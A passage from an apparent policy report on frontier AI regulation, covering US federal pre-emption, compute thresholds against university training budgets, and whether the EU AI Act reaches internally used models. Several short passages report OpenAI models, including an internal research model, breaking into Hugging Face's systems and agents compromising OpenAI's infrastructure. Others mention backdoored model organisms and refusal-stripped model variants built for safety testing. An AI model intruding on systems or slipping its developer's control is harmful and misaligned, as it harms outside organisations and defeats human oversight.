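The draft would also change which laboratories have duties. It counts a developer as a frontier developer only if it has more than $50 million in gross revenue, while the states set no revenue minimum for their lower tier. A laboratory with billions in funding and no sales would be outside the federal rules, and the states could no longer enforce their own development rules against it. At present, it at least has to report critical safety incidents. New York's university exemption would also matter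 much less, because the state could not enforce the duties from which it exempts universities. A university with a frontier model would depend on whatever exemption Congress wrote.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but argues that as written it would do more harm than good because it pre-empts state laws. Competing bills include the FRONTIER Act and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, both named in Fortune (2026) by an advocate at the Alliance for Secure AI who wants a federal framework partly for legal clarity.

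The Democrats' gains in the November 2026 elections have changed the prospects for federal AI legislation, but the outcome is still uncertain. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that members want stricter rules but need a bill that can survive a presidential veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Its members take office on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act and the first parts of the Illinois law take effect.

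## How much computing power universities use, compared with the legal thresholds

Academics in California and Illinois have no university exemption if they pass 10^26 operations. The EU's thresholds are lower, at 10^23 for general-purpose models and 10^25 for systemic risk. Ordinary research groups work far below all three thresholds, but a few public projects have passed 10^23 and are approaching 10^25.

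### What ordinary research groups can use

*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports an April 2024 survey of AI academics about the equipment available to one person or project. The typical academic could use four GPUs for days at a time. Most used them for tasks such as fine-tuning and training small models, and 17% had run experiments in training models of under a billion parameters from scratch. The survey recruited respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so the sample may not represent the field.

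Four of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips can do about 10^21 useful operations in a week, which is a hundredth of the EU's lowest threshold and a hundred-thousandth of California's. Many respondents had slower equipment, such as the RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card. Four of those would do less than a tenth as much.

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), an older survey of language-technology researchers that included people at companies, found that access to GPUs was very uneven. About 88% of participants had access to less than 10% of the GPUs, and 57% had been unable to run experiments for lack of computing power. These researchers have too few chips to come close to a legal threshold.

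More public money would still leave most university researchers below the legal thresholds. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, a 2024 workshop report written for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), predicts that few researchers would need hundreds of GPUs for weeks, while many would need four to eight.

Stanford is better equipped than most universities. Its Marlowe cluster finished its first dedicated large run in 2026, using 192 H100s to train a model called PSI-32B, according to Stanford's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2*. Used efficiently, that many chips would reach 10^23 operations in about 15 days, but they would need four years to reach 10^25 and 41 years for 10^26.

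### The largest public models

Universities now produce very few of the best-known models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025, five from collaborations between companies and universities, and one from academia alone. The count comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training. "Notable" means highly cited, state of the art or historically significant, so the count can leave out a large public model.

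The largest well-documented university model appears to be the newest version of Switzerland's Apertus. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes training the 70-billion-parameter version on about 2 trillion more tokens. The token counts and speeds logged for each stage imply about 1.1 × 10^24 further operations, bringing the total from 6.74 × 10^24 to roughly 7.8 × 10^24. If the true figure were 30% higher, the model would be just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

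*K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) reports that Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 12.25 trillion tokens, or about 5.1 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, used 1,024 H100s for about 56 days on its 32-billion-parameter model. That much chip time allows about 2 × 10^24 operations at most. *FLM-101B* (2023) estimates that Tsinghua University's GLM-130B, from 2022, took 4.2 × 10^23 operations.

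Two smaller projects used computing power near the EU's first threshold. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, trained its largest Delphi model with 10^23 operations to test whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. Marin's *About Delphi* calls the model "a research artifact, not a production model". The other project, a study of brain tissue, trained its models on JUPITER, a German public supercomputer. The training runs took 9.4 × 10^22 operations in total, according to *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026).

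| Model | Training compute | Relative to 10^23 | Relative to 10^25 | Relative to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 78 times | 78% | 8% |
| K2-V2 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 51 times | 51% | 5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | up to 2 × 10^24 | up to 20 times | up to 20% | up to 2% |
| GLM-130B | 4.2 × 10^23 | 4 times | 4% | 0.4% |
| Delphi, largest run | 10^23 | equal | 1% | 0.1% |
| Brain-tissue models, all runs | 9.4 × 10^22 | 94% | 0.9% | 0.09% |

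The American threshold leaves universities plenty of room, since even the Apertus team would have to use about 13 times as much computing power for training to reach it. The EU's systemic-risk threshold is much closer. The EU's lowest threshold is too low to exclude large public projects, although the brain-tissue models would probably fall outside the general-purpose rules because they do a narrow job.

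Delphi has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took 9 × 10^22 operations, just under the 10^23 threshold, so a different counting method could put it over. The project also suggests that some scientists can stay well below the threshold, because Marin predicted this run's final training error to within 0.2% from experiments that used 300 times less computing power.

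By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, none of them from a university. One of the 33, GLM-4, at an estimated 1.2 × 10^25 operations, is a successor to Tsinghua University's GLM-130B, which was below the threshold. GLM-4 was developed by Zhipu AI, a company that Tsinghua researchers founded.

### The price of 10^26 operations

The number of chip-hours in a training run is the number of operations divided by what one chip usefully does in an hour:

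chip-hours = operations ÷ (useful operations per second × 3,600)

An H100 can do at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Developers get only part of that speed because chips lose time waiting for data and for each other. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that Meta reached 38–43% of the maximum when it trained Llama 3.1. A reasonable estimate for an efficient developer is therefore 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

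At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. The Olmo team values an H100 at $2 an hour, so the run would cost about $140 million. It would take nearly eight years on 1,000 chips.

Less efficient developers would pay more. Epoch AI assumes that some Chinese companies achieve 15–35% of their chips' peak speed, in which case a run of 10^26 operations would cost them between $160 million and $375 million. The original Apertus run used about 6 million chip-hours, which works out to an average of 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second on each chip. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take 89 million chip-hours and cost about $180 million.

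The newer Blackwell chips, including the Blackwell Ultra chips that Ai2 began using in 2026, are a little over twice as fast as an H100. If one does 9 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the run takes about 31 million chip-hours, or three and a half years on 1,000 chips. At $4 per chip-hour, the run costs about $125 million. Above $4.50, the newer chips would save no money compared with H100s.

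Some developers also train in an 8-bit format, which can nearly double a chip's speed. The state laws count operations regardless of format, so 8-bit training on the newer chips, at $4 an hour, could lower the price of reaching the threshold to about $60 million in the best case.

By the same arithmetic, reaching the EU's lowest threshold of 10^23 operations would cost about $140,000 on H100s at $2 an hour, which a single research grant could cover. Even a small model can pass this threshold if it is trained on enough text. *ÜberWeb* (2026) estimates that SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and LFM-2.5, with 1.2 billion, each took about 1.9 × 10^23 operations. Training either model the same way would cost a university group around $260,000. Reaching the threshold for systemic risk would cost about $14 million.

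These prices cover only the chips for one successful run. The long training runs for both sizes of Apertus 1.5 used about 2 million chip-hours, but the project's allocation of 9 million also had to cover experiments, evaluation and later training stages. The main run is a larger share of the work when a developer starts from scratch, so the 9-to-2 ratio probably overstates the extra cost. Still, a university would need a budget well above $140 million to plan a run of 10^26 operations.

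For the largest companies, $140 million is a small sum. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, which averages roughly $140 million a day.

### How long the gap could last

At $2 per GPU-hour, the original Apertus run would have cost about $12 million. Computing would have to become about 15 times cheaper for $12 million to buy 10^26 operations.

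Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a rough idea of how fast computing is getting cheaper. In its main scenario, the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, while investment in them grows about threefold. The difference, roughly a factor of 1.5, comes from better chips and longer runs. If all of it came from cheaper computing, the cost of computing would fall 15-fold in six to seven years. If computing became only 1.3 times cheaper each year, the same fall would take about ten years.

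A larger public budget could close the gap sooner. NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a programme in which Ai2 builds open models for American scientists. If Ai2 spent the whole $152 million on H100 time at $2 an hour, it could buy about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is roughly the threshold. It will not do that, because the programme is meant to produce a whole set of models.

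Public supercomputers are already large enough, in principle, to reach 10^26 operations. Alps, the Swiss machine on which the Apertus team worked, has 10,752 suitable chips, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). At the speed of the original Apertus run, the whole machine would need about 11 months. JUPITER, with about 24,000 of the same chips, would need about five months. The European Commission plans AI gigafactories with around 100,000 advanced chips each, enough to reach 10^26 in about five weeks. These times are optimistic because chips work less efficiently in larger groups.

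Getting exclusive use of a public machine is the harder problem. Xu and colleagues had at most about 600 of the 2,688 groups of four chips on Alps, and shared those with related projects. For about two weeks another project needed the entire machine, so Xu's team had to train at night and at weekends. A government would have to turn away hundreds of other scientists for months to train one frontier model.

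The American consortia make little difference to this for now: New York exempts Empire AI anyway, and California's CalCompute is still only a plan.

### How many models pass each threshold

The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts the total at the end of each year:

| End of year | Models above 10^26, median forecast | 90% range |
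|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 3–11 |
| 2026 | 24 | 12–38 |
| 2027 | 47 | 27–81 |
| 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |

Epoch AI's separate forecast, which counts only notable models, is similar. Epoch AI expected about 30 by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. There are far more models than developers (OpenAI alone released 19 notable ones in 2025), so the number of organisations with duties should grow more slowly.

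The lower thresholds already cover many more models. Epoch AI knew of 11 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but by May 2025 there were at least 324. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from about two dozen at the end of 2024.

Outsiders can't check these totals exactly, because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI labels its weakest estimates "speculative", meaning they could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. It put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, for example, but thought the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model could be on either side of the American threshold.

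According to Epoch AI, training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will therefore cover more and more models that are well behind the best. Lawmakers could raise the threshold, which would also let universities train larger models without reaching it, but this would release some companies from duties they have today.

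### Capable models below the thresholds

Training compute predicts the abilities of ordinary language models fairly well. Epoch AI estimated models' training compute from their benchmark scores, and its estimates differed from the known figures by a factor of 2.2 on average. Some models scored much better than their training compute suggested. DeepSeek-V2 was trained with 10^24 operations but scored like a model trained with nearly five times as many.

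One university model, K2-V2, may already perform like models above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Epoch AI's method put the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, above the threshold at 1.5 × 10^25 floating-point operations, although the actual figure was below it at 7.9 × 10^24. The K2 Team reports that K2-V2 outperformed Qwen2.5-72B in the team's own tests, with about a third less computing power. Xu and colleagues, who also build open models, acknowledge that models with fully public data and code still trail others with downloadable weights.

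Stanford HAI is too generous in describing Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Think 32B as comparable on several benchmarks to Grok 4, a leading model of mid-2025. Its own chart shows Olmo at 78.1% and Grok 4 at 92.7% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, which means Olmo got three times as many answers wrong. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, at least 250 times as many as Olmo 3 32B. Stanford HAI also credits Olmo's results to cleaner training data "alone", although Ai2 used reinforcement learning as well.

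Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's output, further weakens the link between compute and capability, because the small model's compute count leaves out what was used to train the larger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them prepared with its much larger R1 model. The small model solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Mathematics is a favourable test for such models, and part of the improvement came from letting the small model reason at length before answering.

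Extra computation at the time of use does not count towards any of the training thresholds. Apertus 1.5 has a "thinking" mode that users can switch on for each request. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it raises mathematical reasoning scores by up to 20 points but lowers the score on a chart-reading test from 78.7% to 66.0%. Because this extra computation can change scores without changing the model, Epoch AI does not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models.

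The laws mainly target dangerous abilities, for which there is less evidence. Xu and colleagues tested both sizes of Apertus 1.5 on hazardous knowledge. The smaller model answered 53.5% of the questions correctly and the larger one 56.7%, though the larger one took more than eight times as much computing power to train. Answering questions is much easier than making a weapon, so the gap in practical ability could be wider. But a threshold anywhere between the two models would have separated developers whose models scored almost the same on this test.

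Xu and colleagues think the main protection against misuse of Apertus is its limited ability, because users can get around its refusals. They therefore made versions with the refusals removed, tested whether these would help with weapons or cyberattacks, and gave outside evaluators access before release. California's law would not have required any of this even if the model were ten times larger, and the EU would not require it for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

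## Whether frontier developers' internal models count as scientific research

AI companies often start using a new model internally months before they release it, and much of that use is AI research. If this counts as scientific research under the EU's AI Act, the most capable models in existence could be exempt from the Act for as long as they are used only inside the company. Otherwise, a company may have to comply well before release.

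California and New York explicitly address internal use of models by requiring large developers to report on its risks. The AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment, so lawyers have to infer how it applies from definitions taken from product law.

### How much work internal models do

Pistillo notes that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. The lead can be longer, as when OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

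METR has also measured the length of software tasks, in hours of human work, that models can complete half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, that length doubled about every seven months. At that pace, a model two months ahead can handle tasks about a fifth longer. This gives the company a modest advantage, unless its internal models also speed up the research that leads to the next ones.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at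 monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of these agents a day.

Internal models can also be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request. An internal model may be able to read the company's code and start training runs, which customers' chatbots cannot do.

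In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. The same month, OpenAI shut down a computing service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that some training of OpenAI's newest models stopped for two weeks. The Hugging Face break-in shows that a model can do damage outside the company before release, which product law does not really account for.

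### Putting a system into service for the company's own use

Pistillo's commentary starts with AI systems, as distinct from the models inside them. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", and Pistillo reads "supply" as making the system available. The definition of an AI system does not depend on whether its users are customers or employees. A company that builds a coding agent and makes it available to its own engineers has therefore arguably put it into service.

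The scientific-use exclusion in Article 2(6) supports the reading that the Act can apply to in-house use. It excludes systems put into service solely for science, many of which never leave the laboratory that built them. Lawmakers would have had little need to exclude these systems if in-house use were always outside the Act.

Location complicates the matter because most frontier developers are American. Suppose a company in San Francisco gives an unreleased coding agent to its engineers in Dublin. The company has supplied the agent for its own use in the EU, and its Irish office is also a deployer. If only the engineers in San Francisco use the agent but they send its results to Dublin, Pistillo thinks the Act could still apply, because it also covers foreign providers and deployers when people use a system's output in the EU.

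A company that kept both the agent and its results in California would have a much stronger case that the Act doesn't apply to it. Pistillo acknowledges that nobody knows yet how authorities will interpret "in the Union".

Even if the Act covers internal systems, it imposes few obligations on most of them. Coding agents and programs that plan experiments are not normally high-risk. The company would have serious duties only if it used the system for something on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire. For AI research, it matters much more whether the rules for general-purpose models apply, particularly the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk.

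### The model inside the system

The rules for general-purpose models apply once a provider places a model on the market, and a company that uses its model only internally does not seem to have done that. Pistillo offers two ways to address this problem.

One approach is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The definition covers supply for use in the course of a commercial activity, and an AI company's research department is part of a business. The Commission's guidelines also list a model used for "internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. But Pistillo has doubts about this approach because it would leave almost no difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

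He finds the other way more persuasive. It relies on recital 97, under which a provider that builds its own model into its own system, and then puts that system into service, should be considered to have placed the model on the market. The argument has three steps:

1. An AI researcher or coding agent needs more than a model. It needs software that lets it read files, run programs and see the results, so the company has to build the model into a system.
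2. The company puts that system into service when its staff start using it.
3. Under recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market, and the duties for general-purpose models apply.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on the company's Gemini models, shows how common the first step is. Google has used it to improve its data centres, its chip designs and the training of Gemini. On this argument, a model that wasn't connected to anything would stay outside the Act, but it would be of little use. Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion about most internal models that do operational work.

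A company that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations would then have to meet the systemic-risk duties once its employees started relying on it. Based on METR's average lead, that would be about two months before launch. The duties would apply even if the company never released the model.

### Research on a model and research with one

Pistillo argues that the development-phase exclusion in Article 2(8) covers work done on a system or model before its own release or first use, but not what the company later does with it. On this reading, the research a company does before release is not always excluded, though it may seem to be.

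A company that uses model A to design an unreleased successor, model B, cannot avoid its duties for A by pointing out that its engineers are doing research on B. Article 2(8) excludes their work on B, so the company has no duties for B while developing it. But A is a tool the engineers already use, like their computers and office software, and recital 25 keeps the Act in force for other AI systems that people may use in research.

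It is hard to tell when an internal model leaves the development phase. Anthropic has described deploying several unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6 internally late in training, to a growing number of staff. If twenty engineers use a model to look for faults, they are testing it, but if two thousand use it for their ordinary work, it is in service, even if the company records its mistakes and trains it further. The exclusion ends somewhere between these two cases, and Kwon and Casper stress that there may be no single day on which this happens.

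Pistillo also leaves open whether the exclusion covers every stage of development, from early experiments to the final training that makes a model safe and useful. It probably does, because Article 2(8) refers to "any" research, testing or development activity.

### A comparison with chemicals law

That leaves Article 2(6) as the main exemption that could cover an internal model, at least in Pistillo's account. The Act does not define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction and exempts scientific research from some of its duties.

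REACH defines scientific research and development as experiments, analysis or research under controlled conditions using less than one tonne of a substance a year. According to guidance from the European Chemicals Agency, conditions are controlled if measures limit people's exposure and the risk to the environment. For example, a laboratory might restrict handling to qualified staff and collect the waste afterwards. Product and process research, by contrast, is scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance. The agency's examples include improving a production process in a pilot plant or a full-scale factory.

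A chemist who makes 200 grams of a new solvent to measure what it dissolves is doing scientific research, while a company that makes five tonnes of it to find out whether the process still works in bulk is doing product research. Pistillo derives two tests from this distinction: the scale of the work, including how well the researchers control it, and its purpose.

The comparison with REACH works better for scale than for purpose. A company chemist who makes 200 grams of a coating that the employer hopes to sell seems to fit both REACH definitions, and Pistillo notes that the regulation does not rank them. The agency's guidance also counts small-scale routine quality control as scientific research. Article 2(6) is stricter, because a project with a commercial aim alongside its scientific one does not meet the "sole purpose" requirement. An AI company therefore has to show more than that its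 project is small and well controlled.

The AI Act's research exemption, Article 2(6), also has no size limit equivalent to the one-tonne limit for chemicals. Training compute would be an obvious measure, but none of the Act's compute thresholds applies to the exemption. A size limit on models would also protect people less reliably than a quantity limit on a chemical, because anyone who obtains one copy of a model can make more.

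### Four projects inside an AI company

The table applies the two tests to four kinds of internal work, using Pistillo's examples where he gives them.

| What the company builds | Small and controlled? | Separate from product development? | Within Article 2(6)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model with a deliberate flaw, to study the flaw | Yes | Mostly | Probably |
| A simplified model, to study how models compute | Yes | Yes, unless the company uses the results in its products | Probably |
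| A system that looks for ways to train models more cheaply | Sometimes | No | Probably not |
| An automated AI researcher that helps build the next commercial model | No | No | No |

Safety researchers sometimes deliberately give a model a flaw so they can study it. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists breed to study disease. For example, researchers have trained models with a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret signal, and then checked whether ordinary safety training removed it. Others have given a model a hidden objective to see whether auditors could find it. These models exist only for the experiment and nobody would want to sell them, so they fit the scientific research exclusion well.

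The second kind belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. OpenAI trained models with a design similar to the long-outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their internal connections to zero so that the rest were easier to follow. These models are not useful as products. If OpenAI later used the method to check models routinely before release, the resulting tool would have a purpose besides research and would probably lose the exclusion.

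In both cases, the exclusion covers only the model that the researchers built for the study. Using an unreleased frontier model to write their code or analyse their results does not change that model's legal status.

Pistillo considers work on training efficiency, such as better use of graphics chips, to be product-oriented. He says the same of new training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems. Article 2(6) therefore does not favour safety research as such. A company may be exempt if it builds a model to understand a flaw, but probably not if it builds one to fix the flaw in its product.

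Pistillo's purpose test may be too broad for universities. He suggests treating any work related to "the enhancement and scaling of AI capabilities" as product-oriented. A doctoral student who invents a faster way to train models would fail that test, even without a product or company involved. Much of academic machine learning aims to make models better at something. It would make more sense to ask whether the researchers are working towards a product of their own or their partner's. However, a frontier laboratory with no products yet could then claim to be doing pure science. The student can still rely on Article 2(8) until the model is released or in use.

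The automated AI researcher is the most important case, and it is harder to decide than the table suggests. A company that builds a system to do nothing except AI research can truthfully state that research and development is the system's only purpose, so the dispute is about whether that research is "scientific". Under the GDPR's broad concept of research, the company could argue that it is. But the research leads to the company's next commercial model, and recital 25 would have little point if scientific research included that. Kwon and Casper also think that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify.

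A developer would have a better claim to a research exemption if it used its automated researcher only to study questions such as how small models learn grammar, published the answers and did not use them in its training methods, but few companies would pay for a system with those restrictions.

### Large experiments and findings that reach products later

A test that limited scientific research to laboratory-scale work would exclude some pure science. Pistillo mentions the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, where a collaboration with around 3,000 authors wrote one of the papers announcing the Higgs boson, and the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme. Neither project set out to develop a commercial product. The GDPR's recital on scientific research does not mention scale.

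Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of Pistillo's argument, accepts that the Commission might decide to include research on a very large scale. That seems right, because scale is some evidence of purpose. A company rarely spends $100 million on a training run purely for scientific research. But Article 2(6) provides no basis for treating scale as a separate requirement.

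Purpose is also hard to judge, because basic findings often end up in products. In Pistillo's example, an AI system devises and tests a new way for models to learn, and the company later bases its next generation of models on it. If that later use means the discovery wasn't scientific research, almost no research at an AI company is safely exempt, because any result about how models learn might one day improve a model. If the later use doesn't matter, the company can call all its early work basic research and decide afterwards which parts to use.

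A court could look at what the company planned when the work began, using project budgets, the team's targets and the rules on publication as evidence. A group looks scientific if it may publish whatever it finds, but not if its results go straight to the engineers training the next model. Outsiders would rarely see this evidence unless an authority demanded it.

### The case that purely internal models are outside the Act

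The discussion so far assumes that recital 97 brings internal models under the Act. The opposing view relies on Article 2(1)(a), which covers providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models mentions only placing on the market. Lawmakers could have used both terms for models too, so a company that uses its model without supplying it to anyone has arguably done nothing that triggers the duties. The research exception in Article 3(63) supports this reading because it lasts until a model is placed on the market.

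Recital 97 contains the sentence most favourable to the companies. Under it, the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are "not essential for providing a product or a ..." and do not affect people's rights.

Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote but does not weigh it against his argument about integration. The words "in any case" suggest that it prevails even when the company has built the model into a system and put that system into service. If so, it would exempt some internal models that have nothing to do with science, and Article 2(6) would not be the only available exemption.

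The sentence exempts only some internal uses. A company whose lawyers use an unreleased model to summarise contracts would probably qualify. A social network that used one to decide which posts people saw would not, because choosing posts is essential to its service. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's plan for Grok to read every post and watch every video on his platform for this purpose. Using a model to screen job applicants would not qualify either, because it affects their rights. The Commission's example of placing a model on the market through "internal processes" is consistent with this exemption if it means essential processes.

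A company could argue that research agents are not essential for providing its product, because its public chatbot runs without them and human researchers built earlier models by themselves. OpenAI's figures support this argument for now, since its agents still failed to complete most of the tasks in both time ranges without human help. A critic could reply that a company must develop a product before providing it, and that the agents increasingly do the developing. If they did nearly all of it, the company could hardly call them inessential. On this reading, a model's legal status would depend on how much of the work it did, so a company could gradually lose the exemption as its agents improved.

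The condition about rights might also make the duties apply to a research model that its developer has lost control of. If a model breaks into another organisation's systems and exposes the personal data of that organisation's users, the process is no longer purely internal, even if the company intended it to be. But the duties would then begin only after the harm, too late to prevent it.

Both sides rely heavily on recital 97, and recitals cannot override the articles. Pistillo makes the same objection to recital 109, which would exempt people who only use models for scientific research. If a judge set recital 97 aside, the articles alone would favour the companies, because letting employees use the firm's own software is an odd kind of supply "on the Union market". If the judge followed recital 97, both of its sentences would count. Some internal general-purpose models would be outside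 the rules in either case, so Pistillo's argument goes too far for models, though it is convincing for systems.

Pistillo replies that excluding internal general-purpose models would distort the Act, because it would then cover weaker in-house AI but not the strongest. This is a fair policy point but a weaker legal argument, since a hiring tool built on an unreleased model would still be a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. However, there would be no duty to consider the systemic risks of the model itself. He concedes in another footnote that lawmakers may have wanted lighter rules for models than for systems.

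### An unreleased model that proves a theorem

In 2026, unreleased models began to produce important mathematics. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) disproves two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, with a proof from an internal Anthropic model. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

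If a company uses an unreleased general-purpose model to prove a theorem and publishes the proof, that use is clearly scientific. But Article 2(6) also requires that the company developed the model specifically for science, and companies normally train general-purpose models to build products on them. The exclusion therefore does not apply, even if the model has so far been used only for mathematics.

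The company might cite recital 109 and read its phrase "develop or use" to mean that scientific use is enough for the exemption, but Pistillo rejects this reading.

The company has a better argument about the software around the model. It may have built a system solely for mathematics, in which many copies of the model propose steps in a proof and another program checks them. Article 2(6) excludes "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo raises the possibility that a purpose-built system could qualify even though the model inside it does not. The company would then argue that a system outside the Act cannot bring its model under the Act.

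The argument is flawed because a system can be excluded and still be in service. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider puts the system into service, and Article 2(6) itself describes excluded systems as "put into service". The exclusion would also relieve the company of very few duties, because a theorem prover is not a high-risk system.

The sentence about internal processes gives the company a stronger defence. Proving theorems is not essential to any product, a proof does not affect anyone's rights, and publishing it does not give mathematicians access to the model. If the company used the model only for mathematics, it could reasonably claim that the general-purpose rules did not yet apply. But unreleased frontier models are rarely used only for mathematics. The defence would fail if the company also used the model to screen job applicants, and it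 would be doubtful if the company used the model to help design its successor.

By contrast, the developer of a model trained from the start only to prove theorems could rely on Article 2(6) itself, and the model might be too specialised to count as general-purpose anyway. If two companies published the same proof, one using a specialised model and the other its next commercial product, only the first would be clearly outside the Act. This difference has some justification, because the duties concern what else a model can do, and a general-purpose model good enough to settle an open problem may also be good at finding flaws in other people's software.

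### The Code of Practice on internal use

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that companies can sign and follow to show that they meet the Act's duties. Its chapter on safety and security, for models with systemic risk, covers internal use in several places:

- Signatories assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release.
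- They go ahead with developing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable.
- They treat the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.
- In a Model Report, they describe how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.
- They also outline how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

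The Code's glossary defines use of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors", which includes use by the company's own staff. The Code was evidently written with automated AI research in mind.

But the Code cannot extend the Act. It tells a company how to meet duties for models the Act already covers, so a company that considers its internal model outside the Act can sign the Code and still not apply it to that model. The references to development before release do not settle the matter either. Pistillo warns against confusing a company's duties early in a covered model's life with whether the Act covers a model that is only ever used internally.

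The Code makes the most difference for models that a company eventually releases. The company must then describe the model's earlier internal use in the Model Report, so the AI Office would learn how the model was used in the months before launch, but only after that use had taken place.

For models that stay in-house, Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators would mainly see the company's general safety framework, because detailed Model Reports are due only when a company places a model on the market. They add that signatories should report serious incidents at any point in a model's life. Their conclusion about Model Reports is hard to reconcile with their reading of recital 97. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the company owes a Model Report for it too; otherwise, the general duties behind the framework and the incident reports may not apply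 to that model either.

Even where the Code applies, companies have considerable discretion. They define their own levels of acceptable risk, and Kwon and Casper suggest that a company might treat its offices as a safer setting that needs fewer precautions. Signatories must update a Model Report when a model's abilities change materially, for example because it has gained new tools. But internal models can change every week, and a company could treat each change as too small to matter even if the changes added up to a large one.

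The AI Office could use information requests like those Mätzler describes to ask a company which unreleased models its employees work with. Kwon and Casper object that regulators can only ask about what they know exists, but this is less of a problem with the largest developers, whose executives talk publicly about using AI to build AI. A company that thinks its internal models are outside the Act might refuse to answer, and the resulting dispute could be the first to bring the question before a court.

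## Proposals to redraw the boundary, 2025–2026

Most proposals to change the EU's research exclusions would clarify or widen them. American proposals deal more with which developers should have duties, and one bill in Congress would ban some kinds of AI before anyone builds them.

### The Commission's promised guidelines

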